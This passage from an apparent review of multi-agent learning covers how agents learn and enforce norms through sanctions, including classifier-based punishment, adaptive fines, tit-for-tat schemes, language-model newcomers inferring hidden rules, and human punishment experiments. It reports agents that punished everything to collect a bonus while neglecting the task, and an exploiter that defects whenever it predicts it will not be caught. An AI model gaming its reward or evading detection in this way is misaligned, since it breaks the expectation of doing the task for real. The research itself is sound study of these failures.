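The results were less reliable in a second game, where herders share a pasture and workers can help the grass grow. In two of its five versions, a norm that preserved the grass was found in only 4 of 30 searches and 7 of 30 searches, respectively. In a version where the work had no effect, some agents became workers anyway. They were useful because they weren't grazing, much as tagging reduced the number of harvesters in the commons game.

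Yaman and colleagues justify automatic sanctioning by assuming that a metanorm compels everyone to take part. The search also selects norms for their benefit to the whole group, which no learner is trying to maximise. Their experiments therefore show that suitable sanctions can lead selfish learners to divide the work, but not that selfish learners would choose or enforce those sanctions.

### Pointless rules as a test for language models

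Pointless rules are useful for testing whether language models learn from sanctions, because nobody can guess them from general knowledge. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer controlled by a language model in simulated cafés and shops with a hidden rule, such as queueing in a zigzag. A red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when told the rule. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, reached 55.3% without being told. The models' beliefs about the rule improved mostly after their own violations, even though they could see everyone else's.

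Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that newcomers to a debate also copy habits that nobody enforces. The debate's members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". The newcomers picked up individual members' quirks along with the rule, and kept doing so when this used up a limited word budget. GPT-5.6 Sol was less easily misled in the simulated shops. When Li and colleagues added an unenforced habit to eight rules it had already mastered, it still performed perfectly on six. The difference may be partly because the sanction is clearer in the shops, where a red X appears right after the forbidden move. A newcomer to the debate receives only "No response." and has to work out what was wrong with an entire message.

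## Learning what to punish from other agents' public sanctions

In the Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky and colleagues introduced in 2021 and published in 2023, each agent learns from a public record of punishments what its group tends to punish, and earns a small bonus for punishing the same things. Unlike the red X in the simulated shops and the change of colour in Köster's berry game, these punishments don't enforce a rule that the designer wrote. Groups of agents develop their own rules, some of which help the group and some of which no agent would have picked.

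### A record that everyone can read

The model adds public sanctions to an ordinary Markov game. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever its beam is ready and another agent is in range. The context of that opportunity is what the agent with the beam sees just before it acts. Firing counts as disapproval of what the other agent has been doing, and holding fire counts as approval. All agents can read a public record of the context and outcome of every opportunity. They can't read one another's rewards or policies, which the owners of real systems might want to keep private.

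*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) compares the record to gossip. Agents learn about every hit, and about every hit that an agent could have made but didn't. The second kind of information is less reliable, because an agent may simply have been too busy eating to fire.

Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a context c and outputs Ψ(c), an estimate of how likely a group member is to disapprove. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average, over all the opportunities in the record, of

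−z × log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ(c)),

where z is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval. An output of 0.8 adds 0.22 to this loss if the agent in the record fired and 1.61 if it didn't, so a confident mistake is expensive.

A bonus and a penalty give the agent a reason to act on the prediction. When it fires, it receives the bonus, α, if the classifier's output is at least 0.5, and the penalty, β, if the output is lower. When it doesn't fire, it receives neither. In the main experiments β was twice α, so an agent that ignored its classifier and fired at everyone would gain more than it lost only if the group disapproved of more than two-thirds of its targets. The learning algorithm adds these amounts to the reward from the game and maximises the sum.

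This motive is built in, like the envy that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents. But envy is always directed at agents who are ahead, whereas this motive is to punish whatever the group punishes, which can be anything the classifier can recognise.

### One berry colour, one kind of dirt

The designers tested the model in two games. In the first, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a map with 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. Agents can eat berries or replant them in another colour. A berry is worth 1 point, except that half of the agents get 2 for red and the other half get 2 for green. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour grows back, so a map with a single colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mix.

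The table shows how this affects an agent's score if all agents eat equal shares, not counting the time they spend planting. A score of 1 is one agent's share of the berries from an even mix.

| Berries on the map | Berries per agent | Points if the agent prefers red | Points if the agent prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
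| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Any single colour is much better than a mix, but two problems make this hard to achieve. The start-up problem is that planting red achieves little until enough others plant red too, and half of the group would prefer green. Once one colour is winning, there is also a free-rider problem, because each agent does best to eat while others plant.

The second game is a variant of the river-cleaning game with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and don't grow at all if agents clean both kinds equally. The group therefore has to settle on one kind, and somebody has to clean it, even though cleaning earns no direct reward.

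In both games an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the dirt it last cleaned, and can turn grey again after eating, so grey agents are mostly free-riders. In the planting game, agents at first learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. The designers therefore made agents keep their colour for longer as one kind of berry takes over the map.

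Suppose that agent A in the planting game comes across a grey agent, B, and A's beam is ready. A's classifier takes in what A sees and outputs 0.57. Because this is above 0.5, the network that chooses A's actions receives a signal that the group would disapprove. A fires. The beam freezes B for 25 steps and marks it, and A gets a bonus of 0.2, a fifth of the reward for an ordinary berry. If the output had been 0.40, A would have lost 0.4 for firing. Apart from this bonus or penalty, firing doesn't change A's score, but it takes up a step.

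The record now has a new entry that pairs A's view of a grey agent with a 1. Any of the sixteen agents may later train its classifier on that entry. If A had walked past, the entry would have held a 0, and the classifiers would have become slightly less likely to predict punishment for grey agents.

B, meanwhile, has lost 25 steps of eating. A second hit before the mark fades would take 10 points from B and remove it for another 25 steps. B receives no explanation, so its learning algorithm can learn only that agents who eat without planting tend to lose time and points, and only if other agents punish fairly consistently.

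### What changed when agents punished alike

The designers trained 20 groups in the planting game and 10 in the cleaning game, and compared them with groups of ordinary independent learners that had the same beam but no bonus. The groups with the model earned more in both games, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. These totals exclude the bonus because it represents a motive, not food. In the planting game, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average. In the cleaning game, the groups concentrated on one kind of pollution.

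An average share of "more than half" is modest. If one colour covers half the map and the other two cover a quarter each, berries grow only an eighth faster than in an even mix. But the groups differed widely, and some came close to a single colour, which makes berries grow much faster.

In the planting game, the total number of hits was about the same with the model as without it, and in the cleaning game it was higher with the model. The extra earnings must therefore have come from a change in whom agents hit. In the planting game, the designers checked this by comparing how likely agents of different colours were to be hit. Grey agents and agents in the second most common colour were both at more risk than agents in the group's dominant colour, and these gaps were larger with the model than without it. The added risk for grey agents gives free-riders a reason to start planting, and the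 added risk for the second colour gives planters a reason to stick to the dominant one.

The commons game of Perolat and colleagues lacked this kind of evidence because nobody recorded what agents had been doing before a hit. The new evidence is incomplete, since agents in the new games can also fire to keep a rival away from food. The classifier learned very early to predict hits accurately from a single image. The designers think this suggests that the first "norm" was something simple, such as hitting whoever might take a visible berry or hitting agents of a certain colour.

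### How a small bias becomes a rule

At the start of training, all agents fire more or less at random, so the record contains no real norm. But by chance, some colour will receive slightly more hits than the others. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus encourages every agent to hit that colour more, which strengthens the pattern in the record. The designers call this a bandwagon effect.

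The way the classifier is trained makes the effect stronger than the loss formula suggests. Hits are so rare that a classifier that matched their frequency would almost never output more than 0.5. The designers therefore drew 32 hits and 1,024 passed-up chances from each batch of experience and averaged the loss separately for each group, which gives the two groups equal weight.

Suppose half of the agents in range are grey and half are red, and others hit 4% of the grey ones and 2% of the red ones. An ideal classifier trained in this way outputs about 0.57 for grey and 0.40 for red, so it predicts disapproval of grey agents although 96% of them went unpunished. Its output exceeds 0.5 whenever agents in a given context are hit more often than average. The "group view" that an agent conforms to may therefore not be the view of most of the group, and these agents will probably find something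 to disapprove of in almost any record.

Nothing in this process favours the best rule. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn to approve of blue planters, and the group can settle on the one colour that nobody prefers, as several groups did.

Once a group has settled on blue berries, it is hard to switch to red. With 10 red berries among 374 blue ones, red grows back about 37 times more slowly, and agents that plant more red are likely to be punished. Agents that prefer green have no reason to help, because they earn 3 in the table whether the map is red or blue. This is close to Boyd and Richerson's theoretical result that punishment can hold a group to any behaviour, though here the agents also learned the behaviour themselves.

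Even a poor rule like blue is better than no rule if everyone follows it. By a rough calculation from the table, an agent earns 3 in an all-blue group, compared with 1.33 in an evenly mixed one. Later in training, groups that were mostly blue drifted somewhat, perhaps because no agent likes blue best. One group in the planting game went back to complete free-riding.

The designers don't claim to know exactly how the model selects among outcomes, and they accept that in some games it might produce only harmful or very unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for social scientists who want to simulate how real norms arise, though it would presumably be a drawback for an engineer who wants a particular outcome.

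### Removing parts of the model

The designers then altered the model one piece at a time in the cleaning game, with ten groups for each change.

The most damaging change was to let the classifiers keep learning. In the main experiments, the designers froze them after a set number of steps (50 million in the cleaning game), so that what each agent classified as a transgression stayed fixed while its behaviour could still change. Without the freeze, the group's earnings rose sharply early on and then fell quickly.

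The designers offer two explanations without deciding between them. When an offence stops occurring, the record has no new examples of it, so a classifier may forget how to recognise it and the offence can return. Alternatively, the norm's success may make the record misleading. Once most free-riders have started to clean, many of the remaining hits are stray shots at cooperating agents, and the classifiers learn from them to recommend punishing cooperators. The designers' sampling method would make this second problem worse, because hits keep half of the weight in training however rare they become.

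Having to freeze the classifiers is awkward. The designers chose when to freeze them by watching when they became accurate, and a group with frozen classifiers can't revise its idea of an offence if conditions change.

The second change was to make sanctions private, so that each agent learned only from those it saw itself. These groups still earned more than ordinary learners, but less than groups with the public record. Each classifier had far fewer examples, so its estimate of the norm was probably noisier. The gain without public sanctions matters because Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, object that sanctions outside a simulation are often not public, which leaves too few observations to train a classifier.

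Finally, the designers lowered the bonus from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty from 2 to 0.9. An apple is worth 1 point in this game, so an agent could now profit from an unjustified hit if the hit gained it one more apple. Earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners. Because both the amounts and their ratio changed, this test can't show which of these matters.

The comparison with ordinary learners doesn't separate the benefit of learning the norm from the benefit of rewarding punishment at all, because those learners had neither a classifier nor a bonus. A third set of groups, given a designer-chosen bonus for hitting grey agents, as in Köster's berry game, would separate the two. Such a bonus might well work better against free-riding, but agents wouldn't learn from it which colour to plant.

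Using a single image also limits which norms can form. The classifier receives only an agent's current appearance, with no record of what it did ten steps ago. The games compensate by coloring agents according to their last piece of work. But breaking a rule against eating from someone else's patch, for example, would leave no trace for the classifier to detect. The designers suggest giving it short video clips instead.

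### Agents that punished everything

The bonus solves second-order free-riding by making it worthwhile to punish. It also gives agents a source of reward unrelated to the task.

Tang and colleagues compared their adaptive method with several others, including one they call CNM, in the Coin Game. Two agents move around a five-by-five board collecting coins, and each agent has its own coin colour. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. The agents do best together if each leaves the other's coins alone. Over five training runs, the CNM agents came to punish every action, which earned them the bonus, but they never learned to collect coins and ended with very low scores.

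This could happen with two agents, because each has only itself and its partner to agree with. If both punish everything, the record contains only disapproval, both classifiers predict disapproval whatever the other agent does, and every punishment earns the bonus. The agents agree perfectly, but their agreement has no connection to the coins. An agent would leave this state only if collecting coins earned more than the bonus it gave up, and agents that have never learned to collect coins have little chance to find that out.

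This was harder in the original games, where a target that is hit twice disappears for 25 steps, so no agent can keep collecting a bonus from the same victim. Those games also had sixteen agents, so the hits from a pair that hit everything would make up only a small part of the record. Neither safeguard applied in the Coin Game if a fine there took points and left the target in place, as in Tang and colleagues' own method.

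It is somewhat unclear which model Tang and colleagues tested, because their reference for CNM is to Yaman and colleagues, whose agents have no classifier and don't decide whether to sanction. The name and the bonus fit the Classifier Norm Model, so the reference is probably a mistake, but we can't be sure how closely they followed the original. They were also testing the model as a competitor to their own method. Their result is a good demonstration that the failure can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often it would.

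This problem may not be limited to one method. Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they also tested Schmid and colleagues' method, in which the punisher collects the fine. In a snow-clearing game and a stag-hunting game, its agents did worse than plain independent learners because they pursued the rewards for punishing and neglected the game.

Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing brings the punisher a positive reward. That criticism seems too strong for the Classifier Norm Model, whose bonus represents an inner drive. People in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish free-riders they would never meet again, so some such drive exists. The more serious objection is that agents can satisfy a drive to agree with the group by agreeing on anything, and the model has no other check on what they agree about.

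### Finding out which rules a group enforces

Later work has mostly turned to the easier problem of how a newcomer learns a norm that a group already has. A sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) separates these two functions by dropping sanctions altogether. Its agents infer explicit rules from how others behave and are simply given the motive to follow them, so the method doesn't explain why anyone would obey. They need orders of magnitude fewer observations than agents that learn norms by trial and error. This is because an explicit rule such as "don't enter this area" applies at once to every situation it mentions, whereas a network has to see many images to learn what they have in common.

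Sarkar and colleagues kept the sanctions but made them verbal. In their simulated village, chieftains announce at the start of each round which fruit everyone should harvest, and villagers criticise one another's choices. The newcomer, an agent built on GPT-4, has to work out which chieftain the villagers obey. Before it acts, it predicts whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise a given harvest, then gives more weight to the chieftains whose views match the villagers'. The agent thus learns whose rules count and doesn't have to learn each rule separately. If the chieftain the villagers obey switches from apples to plums, the agent can follow at once, whereas a frozen classifier would still classify harvesting plums as wrong.

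When all the villagers followed one of several chieftains, this agent chose the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every version of the test. A GPT-4 agent without the extra steps often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when few villagers could criticise it. In another test, everybody ignored the village's only chieftain. The agent with the extra steps wrongly obeyed the chieftain when there was only one other villager, but almost never when there were five. The agent without the extra steps kept obeying even while the others criticised it for doing so.

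The tests were small, with three trials of each version and villagers who followed a script. The villagers lost nothing by criticising, and the harvest wasn't really a social dilemma, since the researchers just told the agents that the community did better if everyone picked the same fruit. The tests show that a language model can use criticism to identify an authority, but they provide little evidence about why anyone would criticise.

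Newer models still seem to need help to use this kind of evidence. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, newcomers could see the last ten debates, including messages that complied with the hidden rule, but they largely failed to follow it, even with a model from the Claude Sonnet series. They did much better with an added component whose only task was to make their messages fit the norm. One version of this component compared messages the group had answered with messages it had refused to answer, roughly as the classifier compares hits with passed-up chances. Components that used refusals copied somewhat fewer of the group's irrelevant habits, but still copied many.

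The simulated shops of Li and colleagues come closest to the public record because every red X is public. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it must stay more than six squares away from agents of other social groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without sanction, but kept believing in it until it received a red X for one of its own moves. The Classifier Norm Model would have counted each of those 173 moves as approved.

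The stronger models' beliefs about the rule improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though violations kept providing evidence. Most people who tried the same task said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. The best person on each rule succeeded in 88% of episodes on average, far more than the best model, but this figure somewhat overstates how well people did because it takes the best of several attempts.

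Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it to choose permitted moves and judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule, then tested it on rules it hadn't seen. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7%. But even after practice in judging others, it almost never revised its judgement about a rule in response to another agent's actions.

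## Deciding when and how hard to punish

An agent in the Classifier Norm Model either fires its beam or doesn't, and it learns whom to hit from a public record. Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), which Tang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs no such record. Each agent learns which of the others' actions reduce its own reward, and it fines the more harmful ones more heavily. It punishes another agent less often if earlier fines haven't changed that agent's behaviour.

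### Learning which actions hurt

Each agent first trains a neural network, the defection predictor, to judge the others. The network takes in what the judging agent sees and what everyone except the judged agent is doing. It outputs a probability for each action that the judged agent could take. Training increases the average, over actions drawn with these probabilities, of

−(the judging agent's reward) + β × (entropy of the probabilities).

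The first term moves probability towards actions that leave the judging agent with little reward. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal, so the second term keeps the network from settling on one action too early. Despite the predictor's name, a high probability means that the action would hurt the judging agent, not that the other agent is likely to take it.

Ideally, this training makes the network assign each action a probability proportional to exp(−reward ÷ β). Suppose five players have 1 token each and the experimenter triples the pot, which is then split equally. Each token another player contributes earns the judging agent 0.6. If β is 1, the network should assign a probability of 65% to keeping the token and 35% to contributing it.

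An action counts as a defection if its probability is above average (above 50% when there are two actions). The agent then imposes a share of the full fine and pays the same share of the full fee. This share is the action's probability divided by the probability of the most harmful action. When the game allowed partial contributions, players who kept everything paid the full fine, those who contributed 0.1 paid 79% of it, those who contributed 0.2 paid 70%, and full contributors paid nothing.

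The scale is relative, so the most harmful action available receives the full fine even if it does little harm. If five actions are all harmless and the network gives them probabilities of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19, the first counts as a full defection. The formula also uses only the judging agent's own reward, so a competitor that reaches an apple first could count as a defector.

### Giving up on agents that don't respond

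To decide how often to punish, the agent divides time into windows and records how often the other agent defected in each. Punishment has failed in a window if defections were at least as frequent as in the window before, or close to their earlier average. Windows with hardly any defections always count as successes. The probability of punishing the next defection is

p = 1 − (windows in which punishment failed) ÷ (windows assessed so far).

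Against an agent that always defects, p stays at 1 for three windows, because the method treats the earliest windows as successes. After that, p falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The punisher therefore sanctions this agent less and less but never stops entirely.

### How large a fine deters

Tang and colleagues derive the fine needed in a public goods game with n players, each holding e tokens. The experimenter multiplies contributions by r and shares them equally. Let q be the probability that each other player contributes, δ the fine that each of them imposes on a defector, and b the fees that a player expects to pay for punishing others. The expected rewards are

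contributing: q(n − 1)er/n + er/n − e − b

keeping: q(n − 1)er/n − (n − 1)δ − b.

The first term is the player's share of what others contribute. It is the same in both lines, and so is b, so both cancel when we subtract the second line from the first. Contributing pays more if

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0.

With n = 5, e = 1 and r = 3, this becomes 0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0, or δ > 0.1, the threshold given earlier for this game.

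The experiments roughly agree with this. Tang and colleagues tried fees and fines from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. Fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every fee. A fine of 0.2 did so only with fees up to 0.4, although by the formula it should have worked at any fee. Tang and colleagues suggest that a small fine deters weakly and a high fee makes cooperation harder to learn.

The falling punishment probability might make this problem worse. The derivation assumes that the other players punish every defection in full. If they punish with probability p, the condition becomes pδ > 0.1, so a fine of 0.2 works only while p is above one half. When high fees slow learning, early punishment looks ineffective, p falls, and the fine may stop deterring defection before the agents have learned to contribute. A fine of 0.3 works as long as p stays above a third.

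The same rule gives agents a reason to keep defecting despite the fines. In the main experiment on this game, the fine was 0.7, which deters free-riding only while p is above 1/7. An agent that always defects reaches p = 1/8 in the tenth window, and from then on it gains more from free-riding than it loses in fines. A simple independent learner won't plan for this, but an agent that looked further ahead could learn to keep defecting until that point.

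### Results in four games

Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four grid games, always setting the fee equal to the fine. That fee is high compared with the laboratory games, in which a punisher spends 1 token to take away 3.

| Game | Agents | The dilemma | Fee and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking the other's coin earns 1 point and costs the other 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a snow pile earns everyone 6 but costs the clearer 4 | 2.1 |
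| Stag hunt | 4 | A hare earns 1 and takes one hunter; a stag earns 10 to share and takes at least two | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Some agents can take forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently cuts the value of common berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 |

They compared it with seven other methods. Four were general learning methods with an added punishing action: plain independent learners, LOLA (which accounts for how other agents learn), a method that rewards agents for influencing one another, and D3C (in which agents learn to mix their rewards). The other three were built around punishment: the method of Schmid and colleagues, the Classifier Norm Model, and "RL Punish", in which a second network learns whom to penalise.

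APC did best in all four games. D3C also solved the Coin Game, but more slowly. It did fairly well in the stag hunt, but agents that hunted early left the map and missed their share of later hunts. Agents therefore tended to wait until the last few steps and could miss the chance to hunt a stag together. D3C did worse than independent learners in Foraging, where only APC stopped the special agents from taking forbidden berries.

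To see which parts mattered, the researchers replaced the trained predictor with an untrained one and, in a separate test, fixed the punishment probability at 1. The table shows the group's total reward from the game.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Probability fixed at 1 | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |
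| Untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |

Punishing the right actions is essential, but the adaptive probability raised the group's reward by less than 0.2% in every game. When all the agents use APC, they soon stop defecting, so it hardly matters how often they would punish a defection. The adaptive probability made a visible difference against agents programmed always to defect. The full method punished them less and less, while the version with a fixed probability kept punishing them.

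But the totals in the table and the learning curves for the four games leave out fees and fines, which the adaptive probability should reduce. The results therefore don't show how much the agents saved by giving up on stubborn defectors, or how much of the gain from cooperation they spent on punishment. In human groups, the cost of punishment can determine whether it is worthwhile.

A second weakness is that an APC agent doesn't choose whether to punish. It learns which moves to make in the game, but the formula sets its fines, and it has to pay the fees. The method avoids second-order free-riding because agents can't learn to leave punishment to others, though they still have an incentive to do so. In the five-player game with fines of 0.7, three punishers already take 2.1 from a defector, far more than the 0.4 it gains by defecting, so the fourth could save its fee of 0.7 without making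 defection profitable.

In the RL Punish comparison, agents learned whom to punish, but they didn't solve any of the four games. The networks were trained to maximise the whole group's reward, so selfishness can't easily explain the failure. Learning which punishments work seems to be hard even for agents with no selfish reason to avoid punishing.

### Punishing by ceasing to cooperate

An agent can also punish without a separate fine, by refusing to cooperate for a while. The punisher also loses the benefits of cooperation during that time. This works best with two players, since in a larger group it hurts innocent agents too.

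How long an agent refuses to cooperate after a defection affects how well the refusal deters. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares two classic strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the one before, this totals 7.81, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating. Tit-for-tat makes cooperation the better choice only if each round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the one before, while grim trigger, which defects forever after one defection, requires only one half.

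*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as defection. The agent trains two policies in advance, a cooperative one that maximises both players' total reward and a selfish one. During the game, it simulates how much more its partner gains from each move than from the cooperative policy's move, and adds the difference to a running debit. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough that the partner loses more than α times the debit, then cooperates again. For example, if the debit is 3 points, α is 2 and selfish play makes the partner lose half a point per turn, the punishment lasts 13 turns.

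In the Coin Game, a selfish partner earned 109 points against an agent that always cooperated. Against this agent, a selfish partner earned only 32 and a cooperative partner earned 65. A selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against this agent, but learned to exploit the one that always cooperated.

A version of grim trigger did far worse, with two such agents earning 2 points each, compared with 63 for the agents that kept a debit. It treated any move that differed from its own cooperative policy as a defection and then played selfishly for the rest of the game. It therefore punished cooperative partners for taking a different but equally good route to a coin. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this mistake, because a harmless change of route adds almost nothing to the debit.

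### Judging a partner by one's own results

Sometimes an agent can't see what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point and swim to the other side, where they mature and are worth 3. Each agent is tempted to catch the young fish too, and neither can see the other's catch.

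Their agent looks only at its own total reward. It simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector, and sets a threshold at each step of

(1 − α) × (a low percentile of its reward with a cooperator) + α × (its average reward with a defector).

If the agent's actual total is below the threshold, it plays selfishly until the total recovers. In one Fishery example, which uses the tenth percentile and α = 0.05, bad luck would put the total below the threshold with a probability of slightly under 10% at any given step, even with a cooperative partner. A lower percentile or a higher α would cause fewer false alarms but let a defector go unpunished for longer. A partner can also shorten the punishment by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

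The method worked in Fishery and in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent. But it was too slow when harm was rare and large. In a riskier version of Pong, the opponent had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, so the average loss was the same. Over 1,000 steps, a partner did 5.7 points better by defecting than by cooperating. Against the agent that kept a debit, a partner did 2.5 points better by cooperating, because that agent assessed the expected harm of a move without waiting for the harm to happen.

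### How false alarms start needless punishment

Detection is harder still if the partner is learning during the game, since a cooperative beginner makes many mistakes. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) proposes a strategy called learning tit-for-tat, in which the agent compares two models of its partner's actions. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the two players' total reward, and the other is a flexible model fitted to whatever the partner did. After each episode, the agent resamples its recent data many times. If the flexible model fits better in a large enough share of the resamples, the agent punishes the partner for one episode by trying to lower its reward.

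Clifton and Riché varied this share in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns −1 per step and mutual defection −2. They also tested the agent against an exploiter that simulated the test and defected whenever the simulation predicted no punishment. The exploiter in the table assumed a share of 95%.

| Share needed to punish | Two agents using the test | Agent facing the exploiter | Exploiter |
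|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.28 and −1.20 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| 75% | −1.13 and −1.10 | −1.21 | −1.35 |
| 95% | −1.11 and −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

Two well-meaning agents lost the most under the most sensitive test, probably because they punished each other by mistake, but that test also detected the exploiter. Under the most cautious test, the exploiter earned slightly more than it would have through mutual cooperation. These results are averages over 4,000 steps, and every pairing eventually settled on cooperation.

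*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché, describes the same problem that made grim trigger fail. In the Coin Game, the test could misclassify a cooperator as a defector if the cooperator took a different, equally good path. Their later version treats actions of nearly equal value as equivalent.

False alarms become more likely as the number of players grows. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies games where players agree to choose their moves with certain probabilities, but can see only the moves. If players test ten others for deviations, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%. In the paper's scheme, a single alarm ends cooperation for good. Stricter tests reduce this risk but take longer to catch real deviations, so the threat of punishment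 deters only more patient players. For example, if immediate detection deters players who value the next round at least half as much as the current one, detection after ten rounds deters only those who value each round at least about 93% as much as the one before.

Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests for deviation. One limits the risk of false punishment over the whole game, but is designed for players who deviate in the same way every round. The other checks play in separate batches and handles any pattern of deviation, but doesn't limit the overall risk. With a 1% chance of error per batch, the chance of at least one error over a hundred independent batches is 63%.

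When punishment consists of defecting, a false alarm can also set off a chain of retaliation. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other defects in the next round, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), each player averages 2.5 per round during this alternation instead of 3. Further accidents can lead to mutual defection, which brings the long-run average down to 2.25, however rare the accidents are.

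Inferring a partner's intent helps only up to a point. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that use the known rate of mistaken moves to estimate whether a defection was deliberate. Two such agents cooperated well when 5% of moves went wrong, but at 15% they both cooperated in only a quarter of rounds. They still distinguished accidents from hostility very accurately, but much of the hostility was now real because each was retaliating against the other. Each agent's estimate of the chance that its partner would stay cooperative for five rounds fell from 61% when 10% of moves went wrong to 26% when 15% did. Cooperation didn't collapse like this against a fixed tit-for-tat player, whose strategy can't change.

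Learning tit-for-tat interrupts the chain by letting an agent announce that it is punishing, so its partner doesn't retaliate or count the punishment as evidence of defection. APC avoids the problem because its fines are separate from moves in the game, and the predictor never evaluates them.

People also do worse when they punish under uncertainty. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022, *The cost of noise*) added randomness to punishment in a repeated public goods game. Contributions fell, people put more effort into punishing, and gains dropped by 45%. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016, *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*) found that when information was moderately unreliable, peer punishment escalated and badly reduced efficiency, although it kept cooperation going for longer.

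One possible safeguard is to require several people to agree before anyone is punished. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) tested this in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, where players received unreliable information about who had cooperated, and it didn't increase cooperation. One possible reason is that the monitoring was public, so everyone saw the same mistaken reports and their agreement didn't make those reports more reliable.

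## Punishment of cooperators and retaliation

Unreliable information explains only some of the punishment of cooperators. In many experiments people can see exactly who contributed the most, and some of them pay to fine that person anyway. People who are fined may also pay to retaliate.

### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player pot game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Groups stayed the same throughout. The researchers called punishment antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher, so a player who contributes 3 tokens and fines someone who contributed 5 has punished antisocially, even though both contributed little.

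Punishment of free-riders varied only slightly between cities, but antisocial punishment, in which people fined those who had contributed as much as they had or more, varied widely. It was rare in Boston, but in some other cities it was as heavy as the punishment of free-riders. The table lists nine of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

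| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

When participants could punish one another, contributions ranged from 29% of tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. Contributions were generally lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90 across all 16 cities). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and had no detectable effect in the other five. Earlier, similar experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

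Fines were also less effective at getting free-riders to contribute in cities with more antisocial punishment, perhaps because contributing didn't protect people from being fined. In the pot game, five deduction points normally deter a lone free-rider, who ends with 29 tokens rather than the 32 they would get by contributing. But if the same player would receive two points even for contributing everything, contributing would leave them with only 26 tokens, and free-riding would again earn more.

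Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare-dodging. This is a correlation across a small number of countries, so it doesn't show that weak institutions cause people to punish cooperators.

### How much depends on the first round

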